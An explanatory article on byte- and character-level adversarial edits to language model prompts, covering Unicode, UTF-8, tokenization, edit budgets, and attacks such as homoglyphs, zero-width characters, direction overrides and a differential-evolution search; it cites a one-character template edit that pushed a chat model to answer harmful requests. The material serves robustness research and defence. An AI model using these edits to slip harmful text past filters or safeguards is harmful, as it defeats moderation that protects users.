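# Byte-level and character-level adversarial edits to language model prompts

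## How text reaches a language model: characters, bytes and tokens

A language model continues a prompt by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding one. Byte-level and character-level adversarial edits are small changes to a prompt's spelling or stored form that lead the model to give a wrong answer, although a person reads the text as the same. Examples include swapping two letters, replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one, and inserting an invisible character. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked the language systems of that time, from machine translation to web search, with changes that no reader could see. One hidden change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and three could break most of them.

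Such edits are possible because a person sees shapes on a screen while the model receives a list of numbers, with several conversions in between. The word "paypal" is short enough to follow through all of them.

### From the screen to the code point

A computer stores a number for each character, and a font supplies the shape on the screen. Unicode, the standard that covers most of the world's writing systems, assigns these numbers, called code points. A code point is written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, where A to F stand for ten to fifteen). In plain Latin letters, "paypal" is U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C.

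The Cyrillic letter "а" (U+0430) looks just like the Latin "a" in most fonts. Replacing the first "a" in "paypal" with it gives "pаypal", which few people could tell from the original by eye. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) uses a Cyrillic spelling of this word to illustrate "mixed-script confusables", pairs of strings that look alike although no single script covers both. CircleID described a published spoof that used the Cyrillic letter to make a web address look like www.paypal.com.

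Unicode often gives characters that look the same different numbers, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* gives two reasons. Older character sets already kept such letters apart, and a conversion to Unicode had to preserve the difference. The characters also behave differently. Two look-alikes may have different capitals, or one may be a letter and the other a digit, as with the Cyrillic "б" and the numeral 6. Look-alikes can cause trouble even without a foreign alphabet, and Unicode has mainly created more opportunities for it. Scammers have sent out links to "paypaI" with a capital I at the end, and roughly 30% of the fonts on the computer used to write the consortium's document drew the lowercase letter l and the digit 1 essentially alike.

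### From the code point to bytes

A file or a network connection carries bytes, units of eight bits, so software must turn code points into bytes. UTF-8 is the usual way of doing this. It gives low code points one byte and higher ones two, three or four. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out the bit patterns, of which "paypal" needs only the first two:

| Code points | Bit pattern of the bytes |
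|---|---|
| U+0000 to U+007F | 0xxxxxxx |
| U+0080 to U+07FF | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx |

The encoder puts the bits of the code point in the places marked x. Latin "a" is hexadecimal 61, or 1100001 in binary. It fits the first row, so its single byte is 01100001, which is also hexadecimal 61. Cyrillic "а" is hexadecimal 430, or 10000110000 in binary. These eleven bits don't fit in one byte, so the encoder splits them into 10000 and 110000 and adds the prefixes to get 11010000 and 10110000, or D0 and B0 in hexadecimal.

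The word is therefore 70 61 79 70 61 6C in Latin letters and 70 D0 B0 79 70 61 6C with the Cyrillic letter. Replacing one character turns six bytes into seven. The other five bytes don't change, because UTF-8 never uses the byte of a plain Latin letter as part of a longer sequence.

UTF-8 permits only one encoding of each code point, but Yergeau warns that a naive decoder can accept others, such as decoding the forbidden pair C0 80 as U+0000. The same visible text can also have different valid encodings. If a program saves "paypal" with a byte order mark in front (U+FEFF, an invisible character that identifies the encoding), the file starts with EF BB BF and takes up nine bytes instead of six.

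### Unicode normalization

Some characters have two valid encodings in Unicode. The letter "ä" can be a single code point, U+00E4, or a plain "a" followed by a separate umlaut character, U+0308. In UTF-8, the first is the bytes C3 A4 and the second is 61 CC 88, so a program that compares bytes will treat them as different text.

Unicode normalization removes such differences by converting equivalent spellings into one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent spellings stand for the same abstract character and should always look the same, like the two versions of "ä". Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as a superscript digit and an ordinary one, or the single-character ligature "fi" and the two letters f and i.

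Unicode has four normalization forms, a decomposed and a composed one for each kind of equivalence. NFD splits characters into their canonical parts and puts the accents in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then rejoins the parts where possible. NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps but also replace compatibility variants, which can destroy meaning, as when NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25.

None of the four normalization forms would repair "pаypal". Normalization uses equivalences defined by Unicode, which doesn't treat characters as equivalent just because they look alike, so the Cyrillic "а" stays. Misspellings in unaccented Latin letters also stay, because all four forms leave ASCII text unchanged (ASCII is a set of 128 basic characters that includes those letters).

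### From bytes to tokens

A language model usually takes in text as tokens, which are frequent strings of characters or bytes, rather than one letter or byte at a time. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In a chat product, the software first places the user's words in a template with standing instructions and labels for the speakers, and the model receives the whole as one sequence, as *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes.

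Earlier translation models used a vocabulary of whole words, typically 30,000 to 50,000 of them. They replaced any other word with a single "unknown" token and relied on a back-off dictionary to translate it. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) replaced this approach with byte-pair encoding, a method adapted from data compression. Despite the name, their version merged characters rather than bytes.

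Training starts with single characters as the vocabulary. The program counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a chosen number of merges. Common words end up as one token. The size of the final vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and applies the merges in the order training found them.

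Sennrich and colleagues give a toy case. From the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" the method learns four merges, with a dot marking the end of a word. Here they are applied to "lower", which was not among the four words, and to "lwoer", the same word with two letters swapped:

| Merge | "lower" | "lwoer" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | l, o, w, e, r, · | l, w, o, e, r, · |
| r and · | l, o, w, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
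| l and o | lo, w, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| lo and w | low, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| e and r· | low, er· | l, w, o, er· |

The tokenizer splits the correct spelling into two tokens and the misspelling into four. A merge can only join adjacent symbols, and the swap has separated l from o. Without "lo", the tokenizer cannot form "low", so blocking one merge also blocks the merges that build on it. The ending is tokenized as before because the swap did not change it.

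This is why rare spellings usually break into more pieces. Merges are built from strings that were frequent in the training text, and typos are generally infrequent. But a typo doesn't always change the number of tokens. If someone types "form" for "from", the tokenizer may well produce a single token either way, because both are common words. Lin and colleagues point out that merging can also make a common character rare as a token of its own, because the tokenizer nearly always absorbs it into something longer.

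### Characters outside the vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding over characters did not completely eliminate the unknown token. A character that never appeared in the training text has no vocabulary entry, and merges cannot produce one. Sennrich and colleagues also left infrequent units out of their networks' vocabularies, partly because characters from foreign alphabets had added noise. For such a model, a stray letter from another script could become the unknown token. Two different unseen letters would then give the same token, and the model could not tell them apart.

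Using bytes solved this problem. There are only 256 possible byte values, so a vocabulary that contains all of them can spell any text. GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has such a vocabulary. Its tokenizer runs byte-pair encoding on UTF-8 bytes, according to Wolfram Research's *GPT-2 Transformer Trained on WebText Data*. The vocabulary's 50,257 entries consist of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a document. Other tokenizers keep characters as their basic units and spell out in bytes only the characters that the vocabulary lacks, which is byte fallback in the strict sense. In both designs, an unfamiliar character reaches the model as a sequence of bytes instead of a blank.

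Suppose a byte-level tokenizer has learned to merge p and a into "pa", "pa" and y into "pay", and "pa" and l into "pal". These merges are made up for illustration, and real tokenizers differ. The tokenizer splits the Latin spelling of "paypal" into two tokens, "pay" and "pal". In the spelling with a Cyrillic "а", the first p is followed by the byte D0, so no merge applies there, and the tokenizer produces five tokens, p, D0, B0, y and "pal". Only "pal" also appears in the original tokenization. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Russian text would produce four tokens, because "а" is a common Russian letter and the tokenizer would have learned to merge D0 and B0.

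When a tokenizer builds its tokens from bytes, two texts with different bytes always get different tokens unless software normalizes the text first. Normalization gives both spellings of "ä" the same tokens, but the two spellings of "paypal" still get different ones.

### From tokens to an answer

The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for each token number. It passes the sequence of vectors through its layers and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A classifier, such as a filter for abusive comments, produces a score for each label instead.

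The model never receives the shape of a letter. The vector for Cyrillic "а" reflects its resemblance to Latin "a" only if training put that information there, for example through text in which people had mixed the two. If a user asks which company owns "pаypal", the model has to recover the name from the tokens p, D0, B0, y and "pal". It may do this without difficulty. Different tokens can lead to a different answer, but how often they do has to be measured.

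### Adversarial examples, accuracy and attack success rate

An adversarial example is an input changed to make a model err, though a person would still judge it as before. The idea comes largely from work on images, where an attacker can alter every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text is made of separate symbols, so it can't be changed this gradually. Boucher (2024) explains in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that adversarial examples in text were therefore traditionally conspicuous, until attackers began manipulating the encoding underlying the displayed text.

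In symbols, let f(x) be the model's answer to a text x, and y the correct answer. An edited text x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y, and d(x, x′) ≤ k,

and if x′ still means to a person what x meant. Here d is a measure of the size of the edit, commonly the edit distance, a count of single-character changes, and k is the limit the study allows. The condition on meaning does real work. Changing "now" to "not" is a single replacement, but a model that then answers differently has made no mistake.

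Studies report the damage in two ways. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the edit causes the intended failure. If a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, and an attacker edits those 80 and makes 24 of the answers wrong, accuracy falls from 80% to 56%, while the attack success rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%. An author who divides by all 100 questions will report 24%, and one who also counts the 20 answers that were already wrong will report 44%. All of these calculations are valid, so a rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

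The success rate without any edit matters as much as the rate with it. Lin and colleagues gave several open chat models 100 harmful requests each, with and without a one-character change to the surrounding template. They counted a success whenever the reply contained no phrase of refusal. Vicuna-7B went from 3% to 100%, so nearly all of its failures came with the edit. Falcon-7B reached 84%, but its rate was already 73% without the edit, a difference of 11 points. Counting missing refusals only approximates harm. When the researchers read 80 of the replies themselves, they found that this method had classified 74 correctly.

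### What the attacker can see

Results also depend on what an attacker knows about the model, because the attacker has to find harmful edits among many candidates. Replacing one letter of "paypal" with another lowercase Latin letter gives 6 × 25 = 150 possibilities. A 500-letter prompt allows 12,500 such replacements, not counting insertions, other alphabets or a second edit.

An attacker with access only to outputs submits a text and sees the answer, as any customer of a commercial service does. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged gives almost no hint about what to try next. Boucher and colleagues worked in this setting and assumed nothing about the model behind the service, yet their attacks still succeeded against products from Microsoft and Google.

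Some services return scores along with the answer, so an attacker also learns from failed edits. If one edit lowers a filter's estimate that a comment is abusive from 95% to 70%, the filter still blocks the comment, but the attacker knows to keep that edit.

An attacker who has all of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model privately as often as they like. They can also compute gradients, which show how a slight shift in each token's vector would change the score. Gradients narrow the search for edits, but a real edit replaces whole tokens instead of shifting their vectors slightly, so the attacker must still run the promising candidates through the tokenizer and the model.

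Researchers often use "black-box" to mean access to a model's outputs, with or without scores, and "white-box" to mean access to its weights. "Grey-box" has no settled meaning. Lin and colleagues use it for an attacker who can alter the chat template but cannot see the weights. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot alter the template.

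## What counts as a small edit

The definition of an adversarial example limits the size of the edit, d(x, x′) ≤ k, without specifying what d measures. Researchers use at least four measures: the number of characters edited, the number of bytes changed, the change in appearance, and the change in meaning. All four are small for an ordinary typo, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ widely for other edits. Replacing a Latin "a" in "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" takes one character edit, and so does changing "The shop is not open" to "The shop is now open". Hardly anyone would notice the Cyrillic letter, but the second edit reverses the meaning of the sentence.

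### Edit distance

The edit distance between two texts, or Levenshtein distance, is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, illustrate it with variants of "Hello":

| Variant | Distance from "Hello" | Edits |
|---|---|---|
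| Helo | 1 | delete an l |
| Hallo | 1 | replace e with a |
| Helloo | 1 | insert an o |
| Haloo | 2 | replace e with a, and an l with o |

A program can compute the distance by working through both texts from the left. If the first characters match, it drops both at no cost. If they differ, it takes the cheapest of three options and adds one:

d(S, S′) = 1 + min{ d(rest of S, rest of S′), d(rest of S, S′), d(S, rest of S′) }

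Here "rest" means the text without its first character, and the options correspond to a replacement, a deletion and an insertion. When one text is empty, the distance is the number of characters left in the other. Swapping two neighbouring letters isn't one of the options, so the distance between "form" and "from" is 2, although a typist would count the swap as one mistake.

Edit distance gives a precise meaning to robustness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a model f k-robust at a text S if f(S) = f(S′) for every text S′ within k edits of S. This is a worst-case property, since a single text within k edits that gets a different label breaks it. It is defined separately for each text, so a classifier may be 2-robust at one film review and not even 1-robust at the next. A robust label can also be wrong. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, a classifier that always gives the same answer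 on a balanced yes-or-no task is correct half the time, and no attack can change its output.

### How many texts lie within k edits

Establishing k-robustness by brute force would require running the model on every text within k edits. To bound the number of these texts, Abad Rocamora and colleagues write an empty slot before, between and after the letters, so that "Hello" becomes _H_e_l_l_o_, with 11 places. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, overwriting a letter is a replacement, and blanking a letter is a deletion. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 places, and each place can hold any character of the alphabet or nothing.

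A text of 100 characters, with an alphabet of 96, has at most 97 × 201 = 19,497 texts within one edit. This bound counts some texts more than once. For example, deleting either l from "Hello" gives "Helo", and replacing a character with itself changes nothing. Without duplicates there are at most 19,197 texts, so the bound is close. After one edit, a text can have up to 101 characters and 203 places to edit, so allowing a second edit multiplies the bound by 97 × 203.

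| Edits allowed | Upper bound on the number of texts | Time at 1,000 texts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,497 | 20 seconds |
| 2 | about 384 million | 4.4 days |
| 3 | about 7.6 trillion | about 240 years |

The true figures are lower, partly because two edits in different places can be made in either order. Counting each such pair only once roughly halves the count for two edits. But the count still grows exponentially with k, so beyond one or two edits researchers have to search the neighbourhood selectively, which can miss harmful edits.

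The count also depends on the alphabet, which papers don't always report alongside k. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the characters that occur in each of their data sets. That gave 55 characters for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and 233 for QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers. The QNLI alphabet includes the Cyrillic "а". If the alphabet is all 143,859 characters that Unicode contained when Boucher and colleagues wrote, the one-edit bound for a 100-character text rises to about 29 million. A model that is 1-robust over the characters on an English keyboard could still fail on an edit that introduces one Cyrillic letter.

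### Bytes and budgets

An edit's size in bytes is only loosely related to its size in characters. Replacing one plain Latin letter with another changes one byte, while inserting a zero-width space, which is a single invisible character, adds three. The two encodings of "ä" are two character edits and three byte edits apart. The byte count matters where software works on bytes, as with a byte-level tokenizer or a storage limit. It poorly predicts how unfamiliar the edited text will be to a model, because the model receives tokens rather than single bytes.

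Many studies define their own unit for limiting edits. Boucher and colleagues give each attack a "budget", and each unit of it allows one invisible character, one look-alike, one deletion, or one reordering. A deletion takes two characters (a letter and a backspace) and a reordering takes ten, so a budget of three can mean three extra characters or thirty.

Percentages have a similar problem. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a benchmark of character-level attacks, uses a perturbation level p between 0 and 1 but warns that the same p doesn't make two attacks comparable. In a sentence of n words, the longest of which has m letters, truncating words removes a number of characters that grows with p·n, while inserting characters inside words adds a number that grows with p²·n·m. For 20 words of up to ten letters and p = 0.5, that is 10 characters removed and 50 added, ignoring constant factors.

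### Visible difference

Boucher and colleagues define an imperceptible edit by its effect on the screen. It changes the encoding of a text in such a way that one of two conditions holds:

- software that follows the standard draws the text exactly as before, or
- the drawing changes so slightly that an average reader using common fonts would not notice.

A program can check whether two texts are drawn identically. Checking the condition about the average reader requires either people or a substitute for them. Boucher and colleagues suggest testing whether a computer-vision model can tell the two images apart, or capping the difference between corresponding pixels. The pixel test is crude, because moving a line of text sideways by one pixel could exceed the cap even though nobody would notice.

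Fonts complicate both conditions. A font designer can choose to show a normally invisible character as a number, and a character that the font lacks usually appears as an empty box. Boucher and colleagues avoided this variation in their experiments by using one font with wide coverage, GNU Unifont. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested sending invisible characters and look-alikes over SMS and its successor RCS. The edits arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS. The same edits would stand out in a code editor that highlights unusual characters.

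Some look-alike characters also resemble the original more closely than others. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) notes that the digit 7 has several look-alikes, at least one of which looks quite different from an ordinary 7. The researchers wanted replacements that people could easily read, which is a weaker requirement than going unnoticed, because a reader can understand a text and still see that someone has tampered with it. The experiments in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) also concern readability. Swapping characters for visually similar ones affected human readers mildly or not at all, but substantially reduced the performance of language systems.

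*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) treats "non-suspicion", the requirement that a text appear unmodified, as separate from preserving the text's meaning. How strict the non-suspicion requirement is depends on the setting. A sentence that raises no suspicion in a kindergartner's homework may do so in an academic paper, and people who download a pirated PDF may not care that someone has altered it, as long as they can read it.

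### Change of meaning

Meaning is the hardest of the four to measure, and the usual tool is a sentence embedding. An encoder model converts each text into a vector of fixed length, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. If u and v are the vectors of the original and the edited text, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(x, x′) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

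The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An attack program can compute it for every candidate edit and discard those that score below a threshold.

Only human judgement can determine where the threshold should lie. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether an edit had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed requiring an average of at least 4 ("agree"). Edits from two word-replacement attacks that already used automatic similarity checks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. To reach about 4, the researchers had to raise the sentence-similarity threshold to 0.98 and tighten a separate limit on the replacement words. The wording of the question also matters, because people asked only whether two sentences are "similar" may agree when few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. *Preserving Semantics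 in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes measuring sentence similarity as an open problem, and its experiments also relied on human annotators to check the automatic scores.

For misspellings, a threshold of 0.98 would probably be far too strict. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT, an older language model, on short sentences from the MNLI data set, their edits changed only 1.14 characters on average, yet the mean similarity was 0.85. On longer news texts, one word-replacement attack changed about 15 characters with a similarity of 0.97, while a typo attack changed about 12 and scored 0.78. Scores from different encoders aren't strictly comparable, so 0.85 doesn't convert directly to the scale Morris and colleagues used. Still, the encoder evidently can't correct for typos, most of which readers correct without effort. Like the model under attack, the encoder works from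 tokens, so a misspelling can disrupt both in much the same way.

Negation causes the opposite mistake, a high similarity score for a reversed meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this to a notion of similarity based mainly on topic, which a sentence and its negation share. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that, in two models that match written descriptions to recordings, a negated description lay at least as close to its affirmative opposite as to a paraphrase of itself.

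The vectors may still contain the information about negation, however. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in tests of vision-language models, adding "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The paper attributes the problem to the similarity score, which doesn't use that shift. A better way of comparing the vectors might therefore help, but a plain cosine threshold is unsafe wherever a single "not" determines the answer.

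Fluency does not show whether an edit preserves a sentence's meaning. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues computed it with GPT-2 for three sentences. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A filter for low perplexity would therefore keep the edit that reverses the meaning and reject the typo.

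### Cases on which the measures disagree

An edit's size by one measure is a poor guide to its size by the others. The counts below are edit distances, in characters and in UTF-8 bytes.

| Edit | Characters | Bytes | Visible difference | Meaning for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not open" to "now open" | 1 | 1 | one letter | reversed |
| "12.5 mg" to "1.25 mg" | 2 | 2 | point moves one place | a tenth of the dose |
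| "peace" spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes | 5 | 10 | none in most fonts | unchanged |
| "world" to "rodlw" | 3 | 3 | obvious | hard to recover |
| three variation selectors after each of 100 characters | 300 | 900 to 1,200 | normally none | unchanged |

A limit of two character edits would allow the false opening notice and the wrong dose but exclude both invisible edits. Raising the limit to 300 would allow the invisible variation selectors, which are code points that normally only adjust the appearance of the character before them, but it would also allow any other text of up to 300 characters. For invisible edits, it makes more sense to limit the kind of edit than the number.

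Edit distance also ignores which letters of a shuffled word stay in place, although this affects how easily people can read it. *From Hero to Zéroe* distinguishes an "inner shuffle", which keeps the first and last letters in place and exploits people's ability to read such words, from a full shuffle, which can move any letter. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) rate human readability as low for fully shuffled text, medium for typos and high for text with invisible characters. Yet some of the models they tested could still solve school mathematics problems with every eligible word shuffled, so a model may understand more of the text than a reader does. If a person can't recover the question, a wrong answer hardly counts as an adversarial example, and Zhuo and colleagues accordingly describe full shuffling as a synthetic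 stress test.

### When a changed answer is correct

Edit distance, with the alphabet stated, suits comparisons between attacks that use ordinary typos, and it is the natural measure for a guarantee that covers every text within a given distance. Byte counts suit questions about storage and tokenization. Visible difference, measured in the fonts and programs a moderator uses, suits the question of whether the moderator would spot an edit. None of these measures shows whether a changed answer is an error, because that depends on whether the edit also changed the right answer.

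*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) makes this explicit by introducing an oracle, such as a human judge, whose answer o(x) serves as the standard. If G(x) is the model's answer and x* the edited input, there are two ways to fail:

- excessive sensitivity: o(x) = o(x*), but G(x) ≠ G(x*)
- excessive invariance: o(x) ≠ o(x*), but G(x) = G(x*)

Changing one letter turns "The shop is not open" into "The shop is now open". A model that still answers that the shop is closed is wrong, possibly because the edit had no effect on its answer. An attack success rate that counts only changed answers would miss this error.

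Making a model more stable can make it more likely to miss small edits that change the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, constructed small changes to which certain classifiers were provably robust, even though human labellers judged that the changes altered the correct class. Defences against excessive sensitivity harmed accuracy on such inputs. k-robustness has the same problem if taken literally as a goal. To be 1-robust at "The shop is not open", a model must give the same answer for "The shop is now open", which is wrong. A better goal is stability across texts within k edits that share the same right answer, but someone has to decide which texts those are. Embedding similarity can narrow the candidates, but a person has to check the rest for anything as consequential as a negation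 or a dose.

An edit that preserves a prompt's meaning can still change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Similarly, a translation program should treat the Cyrillic "pаypal" exactly like the Latin spelling, but a filter for fraudulent web addresses should flag only the Cyrillic one.

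## The kinds of edit and what each one changes

When Boucher and colleagues asked Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian, it correctly returned "PayPal". After they replaced a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one, it returned "папа", which means "father". Other edits can cause the same kind of error by adding invisible characters, storing letters in a different order from the one on the screen, or encoding an accent differently. Because these edits change the bytes and tokens in different ways, a system that handles one may fail on another.

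A byte-level tokenizer whose only merges build "pay" and "pal" splits the correctly spelled "paypal" into those two tokens. Real tokenizers have many thousands of merges and would give different token counts, but edits break up their tokens in the same way.

### Typos and shuffled letters

The main typing errors are inserting a letter, leaving one out, hitting the wrong one, and swapping two adjacent letters. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), which tests programs that detect machine-written text, tries each error separately and in a mixture whose proportions come from earlier research on typing errors. It allows at most one edit per word.

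A typo is visible, though readers often overlook it, and it uses only ordinary bytes. In unaccented Latin text, an insertion adds one byte, a deletion removes one, a replacement changes one, and a swap reorders two. Swapping two letters in "paypal" to make "payapl" therefore leaves the same set of bytes, but the tokenizer now produces four tokens. It still keeps "pay" as one token but splits the rest into "a", "p" and "l".

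Shuffling the letters disrupts more of the word. Written backwards, "paypal" becomes "lapyap", in which no p comes directly before an a. The tokenizer can't start either merge, so it produces six single letters. The model receives all the right letters but has to reconstruct the word from tokens that rarely appear in that order. Software can't detect these edits by looking for unusual characters, since there are none.

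### Look-alike and decorative letters

Replacing a Latin letter with a homoglyph, or look-alike, leaves the word looking the same in most fonts. The homoglyph usually takes two or three bytes instead of one, and it prevents every merge that needed the Latin letter. With a Cyrillic "а" in place of its first "a", "paypal" becomes five tokens, of which only "pal" is familiar. If the tokenizer has an entry for a string containing the foreign letter, the model uses that entry's vector. Boucher and colleagues expect this vector to work less well because it comes from rarer text.

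The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that are meant to share a shape and another of characters that people are likely to confuse. Boucher and colleagues took their replacements from the first. They also ran images of the characters through an image-recognition network and grouped the results. This produced similar sets, and the method could be used for fonts that the official lists don't fit. Look-alikes can also consist of several plain Latin letters, such as "rn", which resembles "m" in most sans-serif fonts.

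Decorative letters are easier to notice. Unicode contains complete alphabets of bold, script and other styled letters, mainly for mathematics, and people use them to make names stand out. "𝐩𝐚𝐲𝐩𝐚𝐥" looks like "paypal" in bold type, but each letter takes four bytes, so the word grows from 6 bytes to 24, and a tokenizer without merges for these letters turns it into 24 tokens. NFKC normalization converts the bold letters to ordinary ones, but not the Cyrillic "а".

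The first large test of such replacements, *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, dates from 2019. Its researchers wrote a program, VIPER, that goes through a text and decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to replace each character. The replacement is one of up to 20 similar characters, which VIPER could draw from any of three sources:

- a comparison of the characters' shapes, drawn as images of 24 by 24 pixels (used only in the tests with human readers)
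- the official Unicode names, so that "a" can become any character described as a small letter a
- a short list made by hand, with one accented partner for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters.

Six people then tried to restore the original sentences. Even when VIPER replaced each character with a probability of 80%, they got at least 93% of characters right on average. With the hand-made accents, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly. This was about the same as their score on unedited sentences, which was only 72.5% because people make mistakes even when they copy clean text.

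The language systems converted spelling to pronunciation, labelled parts of speech, grouped words into phrases, or detected toxic comments. Their performance fell by up to 82%. VIPER picked replacements without querying the system under attack, so a search for the most harmful ones could have done more damage. The researchers also found that, apart from a few common cases, the vectors one network had learned for single characters contained almost no information about the characters' shapes. The nearest neighbour of "e" was "é", but most of the next ones were unrelated characters, several of them Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

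### Invisible characters

Several invisible characters have legitimate uses. The zero-width non-joiner stops a font from connecting two letters, and the zero-width joiner combines simple emoji into more complex ones and shapes letters in Indic scripts. These characters usually survive copying and pasting.

Each zero-width character adds three bytes, and its effect on the tokens depends on where it is inserted. Between the two halves of "paypal", it adds three unfamiliar tokens but leaves "pay" and "pal" intact, which makes five tokens in total. After the first "p", it also splits "pay", and the total rises to seven. Older tokenizers that had no entry for the character replaced it with the "unknown" token, but inserting it inside a word still did more harm than inserting it between words.

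*Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) describes an attack called "Zero-Width", which inserts invisible characters into words. The aim is to leave the text unchanged for a human reader. A visible edit can easily spoil the meaning, as when dropping a letter turns "I hate you" into "I ate you". The attack targets the step where software looks up each word in its vocabulary. "Hate" with a hidden character inside is not in the vocabulary, so the software either discards it or replaces it with the unknown token. If it discards the word, a classifier given "I hate this album" receives only "I", "this" and "album", none of which is negative.

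One attack program picked out the negative words in hateful tweets and inserted either one invisible character in the middle of each word or one between every two letters. It required no knowledge of the model. Of 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 11 were vulnerable, 8 of them strongly. Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". The sentence has 16 characters, counting spaces, and the input had 31, enough for an invisible character between every two.

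Spammers were already using the trick in 2018. Pajola and Conti mention a phishing campaign from that year that hid zero-width characters in web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters, and the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed similar messages the same year. Using the trick against machine-learning systems was new in 2021.

### Direction controls and backspaces

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and a page may mix them with English. Unicode therefore has rules for display order, and invisible control characters that override those rules. An override can make text stored backwards appear forwards. To show "paypal", a file can contain an override, the letters "lapyap" and a control that ends the override. This takes 12 bytes, and the tokenizer produces 12 tokens, because it follows the stored order.

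Nesting the controls gives more ways to store a text without changing how it looks. Boucher and colleagues describe a procedure that finds 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them for a text of n characters, or 32 for "paypal". The method doesn't depend on the font, though programs differ somewhat in how they handle unusual combinations of controls.

Reordering is most dangerous where the stored order also makes sense. In one example, the file contained the digits 4321, but a direction override made the reader see "Send money to account 1234". The translation program correctly translated the stored text, producing a fluent French sentence with the account number 4321. Boucher used the same technique to make source code appear to do one thing to a human reviewer but do another when run. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) later applied direction controls, along with the three other edits in Boucher's classification,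 to code that GPT models had to interpret.

Backspaces can keep text in a file from appearing on screen. If a file contains "payx", a backspace and "pal", a program that applies the backspace removes the x and shows "paypal". The tokenizer instead encodes "pay", "x", the backspace and "pal", so the model receives a letter that the reader never saw. The delete character can have the same effect, and a carriage return can make a program overwrite a whole line. ASCII defined all three characters in the 1960s for teleprinters and punched tape.

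Edits that use deletion characters are in practice the weakest of the invisible edits. Most systems don't copy deleted text along with the rest of a passage, so the attacker has to send the characters to the model directly. Boucher and colleagues at first considered these edits largely independent of the platform, but Boucher later found in tests that they left visible traces in most web browsers. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* used only invisible characters and look-alikes for its hidden edits, because both had arrived intact on phones.

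### The *Bad Characters* experiments

Boucher and colleagues grouped these edits into four classes (invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions) and tested all of them on five open models and three commercial services. The experiments date from 2021, so the results are for translation programs and classifiers that predate today's chat models.

The attack needs only the model's output, and it searches for harmful edits by differential evolution, a method that improves a set of random guesses without using gradients:

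1. The program creates 32 candidates. Each is a list of numbers that specifies where the edits go and which characters they use.
2. For each candidate it builds a rival. Some of the rival's numbers come from three other candidates a, b and c, by the formula a + F(b − c), where F is a constant. The rest stay as they were.
3. It runs the model on both versions of the text and keeps the rival if it does at least as well.
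4. After at most ten rounds it returns the best candidate.

The program's objective depends on the attacker's goal. To cause any error, it maximizes the edit distance between the model's new output and its original one. To obtain a particular answer, it minimizes the distance between the new output and that answer. To slow the model down, it maximizes the running time. An attack takes a few hundred runs of the model, which took an average of 432 seconds for each sentence given to a translation model and 18 seconds for each toxic comment.

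| Task | System | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 sentences | translation quality fell as edits increased; separate attacks at least doubled the running time |
| Translation | Google Translate, Microsoft Azure | 20 sentences | edits made for either service also harmed the other |
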